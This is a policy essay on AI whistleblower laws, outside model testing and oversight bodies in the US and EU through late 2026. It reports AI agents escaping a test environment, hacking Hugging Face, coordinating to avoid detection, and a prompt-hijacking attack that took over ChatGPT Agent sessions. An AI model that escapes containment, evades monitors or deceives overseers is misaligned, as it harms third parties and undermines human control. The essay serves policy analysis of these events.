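The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects two kinds of report. One concerns a violation of the law's own transparency rules. The other concerns a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so in one of three ways:

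1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as loss of control over a model or a model theft that causes death. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

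Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update whoever made a report every month and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This largely meets Saunders's objection to hotlines that a single board member could suppress, but the law does not require each report to reach someone outside the company.

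### The September amendments

The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts protected all employees, contractors, board members and officers, until amendments between 2 and 5 September narrowed the definition. Earlier drafts also required outside audits. The final law requires large developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors, and to disclose how far those assessors were involved before a release.

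The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) adds that the law permits forced arbitration, does not spell out back pay or compensatory damages, and leaves unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener could not recall details of the late changes. His communications director said they came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics, the Public Press reported. Wiener called the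 law "a very bold new step" because it protects some reports of dangers that break no law.

The Public Press went too far in concluding that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. Its comparison table marks warnings before harm as "not protected". But a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a danger, or that the company has violated the transparency rules, and either can be true before anyone gets hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the law do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener was therefore right to tell the newspaper that protection applied "before or after" harm. The narrow range of employees covered and the very high threshold are better grounds for criticism.

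### Would an engineer who reports weak security be protected?

Suppose an engineer at a large California AI developer finds that hundreds of colleagues could copy an unreleased model, as Saunders said they could at OpenAI. She reports this to her manager and a federal agency, and the company fires her.

She would have a weak case under ordinary law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the main federal whistleblower act covers only government employees, while private-sector protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act may help staff of publicly traded companies, but only if what they disclose involves securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations, but a company that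 guards its own model badly may not be breaking the law. She could also claim that her firing violated public policy. Luskin thinks this gives Californian AI workers significant rights, but a judge would have to accept that public policy protects her warning.

Grassley's bill would give her a strong case, but it was not law in 2025, so it could not help her then. The bill covers any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to take AI that matches or exceeds the state of the art. She would not have to show that anyone had stolen the model, that the model was dangerous or that the company had broken a law, and her job title would not matter. She would lose protection if she went only to a newspaper. She would probably also lose it if she copied the model to prove her point, because the bill protects only "lawful" acts.

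Under SB 53, the engineer probably counts as a covered employee if she works in security, since her job includes preventing the theft of models. A researcher in Saunders's position, working on interpretability, is less clearly covered. A covered engineer could argue that the weak security creates a catastrophic risk. Besides evidence that the model was easy to steal, she would need reason to believe that a thief could use this particular model to cause mass casualties or enormous damage, for example because it had given expert-level help in a biological weapons test.

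Her better argument would rest on the company's own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased models from theft by insiders and outsiders. If the company states in its framework that only a small team can access the model, and she finds that hundreds of people can, she has good reason to believe the company is violating the law. Even if she is not a covered employee, SB 53 preserves her right to report that violation under California's general statute. Her case is much harder if the company promises only "appropriate" security.

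This supports Toner's argument at the hearing, because a new safety rule gives employees a violation to report. But in this case the developer writes much of the rule by making its own promises, and if those promises are vague, they protect both the model and the whistleblower less.

### Testing by agreement

Saunders's request for outside testing had been partly met before he testified. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

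When Senator Alex Padilla asked about the agreements at the hearing, Toner welcomed them but said their value would depend on the timing and depth of access. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, and advised Congress to ask the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed.

In December 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published results from a joint test of o1, the full version of the model whose preview Saunders had discussed. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their methods and findings on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own safety report but did not include the results. Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's account with the government testers' account, which is much of what Saunders meant by sharing results, but OpenAI had no obligation to allow the next test.

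The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in 2025, and the testing continued. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI had early access and then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. Further work showed that an attacker could combine them with a trick that hijacked the AI itself, then take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

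The British institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without some of the usual safeguards and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Both cases support Saunders's view that testing should continue after release, since CAISI needed further analysis to discover how serious the ChatGPT Agent flaws were. They also show that a company can cooperate closely with outside testers without being legally required to. But this account comes from OpenAI, which could choose what to publish about its own products. A less cooperative developer could also have refused.

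### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make federal testing compulsory. FedScoop contrasted the bill with President Trump's move away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. Testers would try to jailbreak the models with the skill of sophisticated attackers, and would look for signs of deception, loss of control and usefulness to foreign adversaries. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who refused to take part could not deploy the model and would be fined at least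 $1 million a day.

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill's requirements by reporting that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. A developer must take part and provide the information, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to reject a model because of its results, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

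The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach is more cautious than the senators' 2023 framework, which proposed licences from the start. Officials would gather evidence before they wrote permanent rules, which addresses the complaint that government knows too little to regulate AI.

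The bill would make testing compulsory, as Saunders had asked, and include independent testers "to the extent feasible". It would do less for openness, because the testing would be classified and neither the formal report to the developer nor the analysis of the results for Congress would have to be published. The bill has no whistleblower provisions. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

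## Where the proposals stood in 2026

By mid-November 2026, Congress had not turned any of Saunders's three requests into law. Some AI workers had whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 and, since August, under European law. American developers were letting outsiders examine their models more closely than in 2024, but only under voluntary agreements. The European Commission could inspect models and fine their developers, powers that Congress had not given to any federal agency.

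### An amendment to the defence bill

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, remained "stalled in committee", according to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

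The amendment made little visible progress. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists a Grassley–Coons amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 to the same bill. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", so senators may take it up later but don't have to. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. The bill was still pending on 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for Congress to pass it without harming the AI chip industry. Tiahrt was writing about chips, but negotiators who remove technology provisions to get a quick vote could easily drop Grassley's as well.

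The amendment seems to add little to the 2025 bill, which already covered contractors and offered double back pay, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explained in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. A month later, Sayidali and colleagues nonetheless credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors and providing meaningful remedies. The main improvement was a better chance of a vote.

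### What advocates still want

Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but object to a phrase in its most important clause. An employee would have to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, whereas federal employees need only report the danger itself. If an engineer warned that a model gives working help with a weapon and the company fired her, its lawyers could argue that a review opened after her warning was an appropriate response. She would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the review was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle the meaning.

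Another weakness is that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement only against someone who has already made a protected disclosure. An employee who is still deciding whether to speak may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may fear an expensive lawsuit even if she would win it. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the SEC's approach, which treats imposing a silencing agreement as a violation in itself. One SEC case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI could have applied to OpenAI's old exit agreements before anyone tested them in court.

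Advocates also want the law to list loss of equity explicitly as a form of retaliation. Courts might already read the bill that way, but they might also treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value, which leaves a large uncertainty for someone in Kokotajlo's position.

The bill would also leave out many outside testers. A researcher at an evaluation organisation may test a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so she is neither its employee nor its contractor. If she found that the developer had misreported her results, the bill might not protect her from the developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

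Their other suggestions include:

- protecting reports of violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53;
- presuming retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise, when it punishes someone within 90 days of a report;
- protecting workers whose employers threaten their immigration status;
- allowing public disclosure when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent;
- fining companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation.

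The case for the 90-day rule is that an employer's motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns, and she disputes its explanation. The bill already requires such an employee to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The 90-day presumption would help her more, but it would also give some protection to an employee who filed a weak report because she expected to lose her job.

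Sayidali and colleagues call their proposed changes "modest". That word fits the proposed sentence about equity. Fines based on worldwide revenue and protection for public disclosures are larger steps, and they could provoke the industry opposition that the 2025 bill had largely avoided.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Obernolte's office, is much broader than Grassley's bill and also contains whistleblower protections. As a draft, it had less formal standing. Sayidali and colleagues find that both proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect internal and external reports, and bar agreements that force disputes into arbitration, but they consider Grassley's the strongest. The draft also lists a report on the security of data centres and model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Such a report could inform Congress about the weakness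 Saunders described at OpenAI, but it would not by itself make a company fix it.

### Protection under European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of violations of the Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as employees. They can report to their employer or to a public authority. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower after a report must prove that it had a different and justified reason.

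These rules address several of the advocates' complaints about Grassley's bill, and they come closer to the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle than any American proposal does. Their main limit is that they protect only people who report a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An engineer who found that hundreds of colleagues could copy such a model would therefore probably have a breach to report, and would not need to show that theft could cause a catastrophe.

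Europe has also gone further toward providing the clear point of contact that Saunders wanted. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting directly to its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The directive takes effect through national laws, however, so an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

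### Government testing before release

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked frontier developers to submit their models voluntarily for federal review. The review could take place up to 30 days before a developer released a model to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trump told defence, treasury and homeland security officials to develop a classified way of measuring the models' abilities.

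The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article calls the result licensing in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

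That description fits the pressure on companies, since a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products has a strong reason to volunteer for review and accept the government's requests. It fits the procedure less well. A normal licensing law sets out what applicants must show and how they can appeal, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose information about this system.

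Saunders did not specify who could stop a release. In June 2026 the executive branch showed that it could, at least through export controls. But he also wanted developers to know in advance which test results would trigger which duties, and the results to be shared. Because the measurements are classified and the framework is undisclosed, outsiders have little way to tell whether officials are responding to danger or to something else.

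### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private assessors unusually deep access. On 15 October, Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit that had tested o1, would have access similar to that of employees. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

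| Arrangement | Who may publish? | What can the developer or government withhold? | Do results reach the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review under the June order | The government | Officials classify the measurements | Officials had refused to release information about the framework by early November |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Yes, except for redacted material |
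| Assessors at OpenAI | Each organisation, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Yes in principle, though possibly late and incomplete |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical even there.

METR soon showed that an assessor with close ties to a developer can still publish criticism. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples withheld from the public version, so readers could not check all of METR's reasons.

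Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The METR staff have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners represent a regulator and a bank cannot lawfully send them away, while an AI company can decline to renew an agreement. METR also has a role at both companies, so much of the public's knowledge depends on one small organisation.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

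On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. According to a letter from US Representative Casar (2026), investigators later found that the incident involved about 700 AI agents and was larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

Saunders warned in 2024 that AGI could carry out cyberattacks on its own, and that a capable system might learn to hide misbehaviour from its supervisors. Both later happened, whether or not the systems involved counted as AGI. In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) told Altman that the agents had shown concern about getting caught and had coordinated to avoid detection, and that their actions "could be considered a federal crime".

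The incident is also relevant to Saunders's complaint that OpenAI put speed ahead of rigour. Casar wrote that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let evaluations continue both times. This is evidence of weak controls, but it does not show that a release date was the reason. The July incident involved models getting out, so it cannot confirm Saunders's most specific security claim, which was about people who could steal models.

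OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to investigate, but Blumenthal and Casar objected to the limits on that access. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, said that OpenAI had supplied data on only one week. Casar described six days of supervised access to records from 26 June to 13 July. Either period would have left out earlier activity, because Casar dates the first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary to 26 May. Even with broad publication rights, an assessor can report only on the records the company provides.

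Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information, when it told its board's safety committee about the breaches, and why it had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal said the events showed the need for the compulsory independent audits in his bill. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Grassley's bill would not protect an employee for speaking to a journalist in this way.

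OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to Blumenthal. It had answered similar questions from Casar on 31 August by pointing to its technical presentation, a blog post and the outside investigations. On 2 September, Casar called this insufficient because OpenAI had neither released the logs he requested nor said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access.

OpenAI later described broader changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being told to. OpenAI also requires a written safety argument, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.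 These measures address real failures, including one that occurred after Blumenthal's letter. But OpenAI still runs the reviews itself, which was Saunders's objection to its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and 2024.

### Bills for an oversight body

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the *Great American AI Act*. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. These would meet some of Saunders's requests for outside scrutiny and openness. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules because of the OpenAI incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He sought a September markup, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it.

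His amendment would address risks that arise before a model is released. Much of the debate since 2024 has concerned what a developer must do before releasing a model, but OpenAI's models hacked another company during an internal evaluation. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would also miss such incidents if officials used it only as a check before deployment. To prevent a similar incident, an oversight body would need some authority over training and internal testing.

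Other lawmakers proposed oversight through the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's plan for the department to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with provisions for protected disclosures. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate Senate bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. These plans could improve the government's knowledge of the systems it buys, but they are much narrower than a proposal for an overseer of the whole industry.

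Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar went much further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced development, and outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objected that the bill would cover existing technology. The objection shows why a law's thresholds matter. Saunders had not specified thresholds for his proposals, but he did not ask the Senate for a ban.

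### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has much of the authority that these American bills propose. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The 3 percent limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

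This is stronger than the advisory role Saunders had defended for California's Frontier Model Division. It is weaker than licensing in one respect, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before each release.

The first serious test may involve that summer's events. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. But *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission's powers have the same gap as a law that covers only pre-release testing. Developers have a reasonable interest in being free to experiment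 before they sell anything, but that interest is weaker once an experiment damages another company.

### How the forecasts compare with progress

Saunders told the Senate that someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. One relevant measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest public model. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

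The increase averages about three percentage points a month. At that rate, the best score would pass 50% in early 2027, although the remaining projects may be harder. Even that score would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, because an agent can succeed on the index by matching a professional without outperforming one. Remote freelance projects also leave out physical work and many jobs that depend on long relationships with colleagues. On this evidence, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, but Saunders's forecast looked considerably more plausible than when he made it.

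Saunders also estimated a chance of at least 10 percent that a catastrophically dangerous system would exist by roughly early 2027. METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low because their abilities were limited, which suggests that those models had not reached that level by July 2026, at least as far as misalignment was concerned. This estimate is harder to judge, because a 10 percent forecast leaves a 90 percent chance that no such system will appear in time, so its absence would not show that Saunders was wrong.
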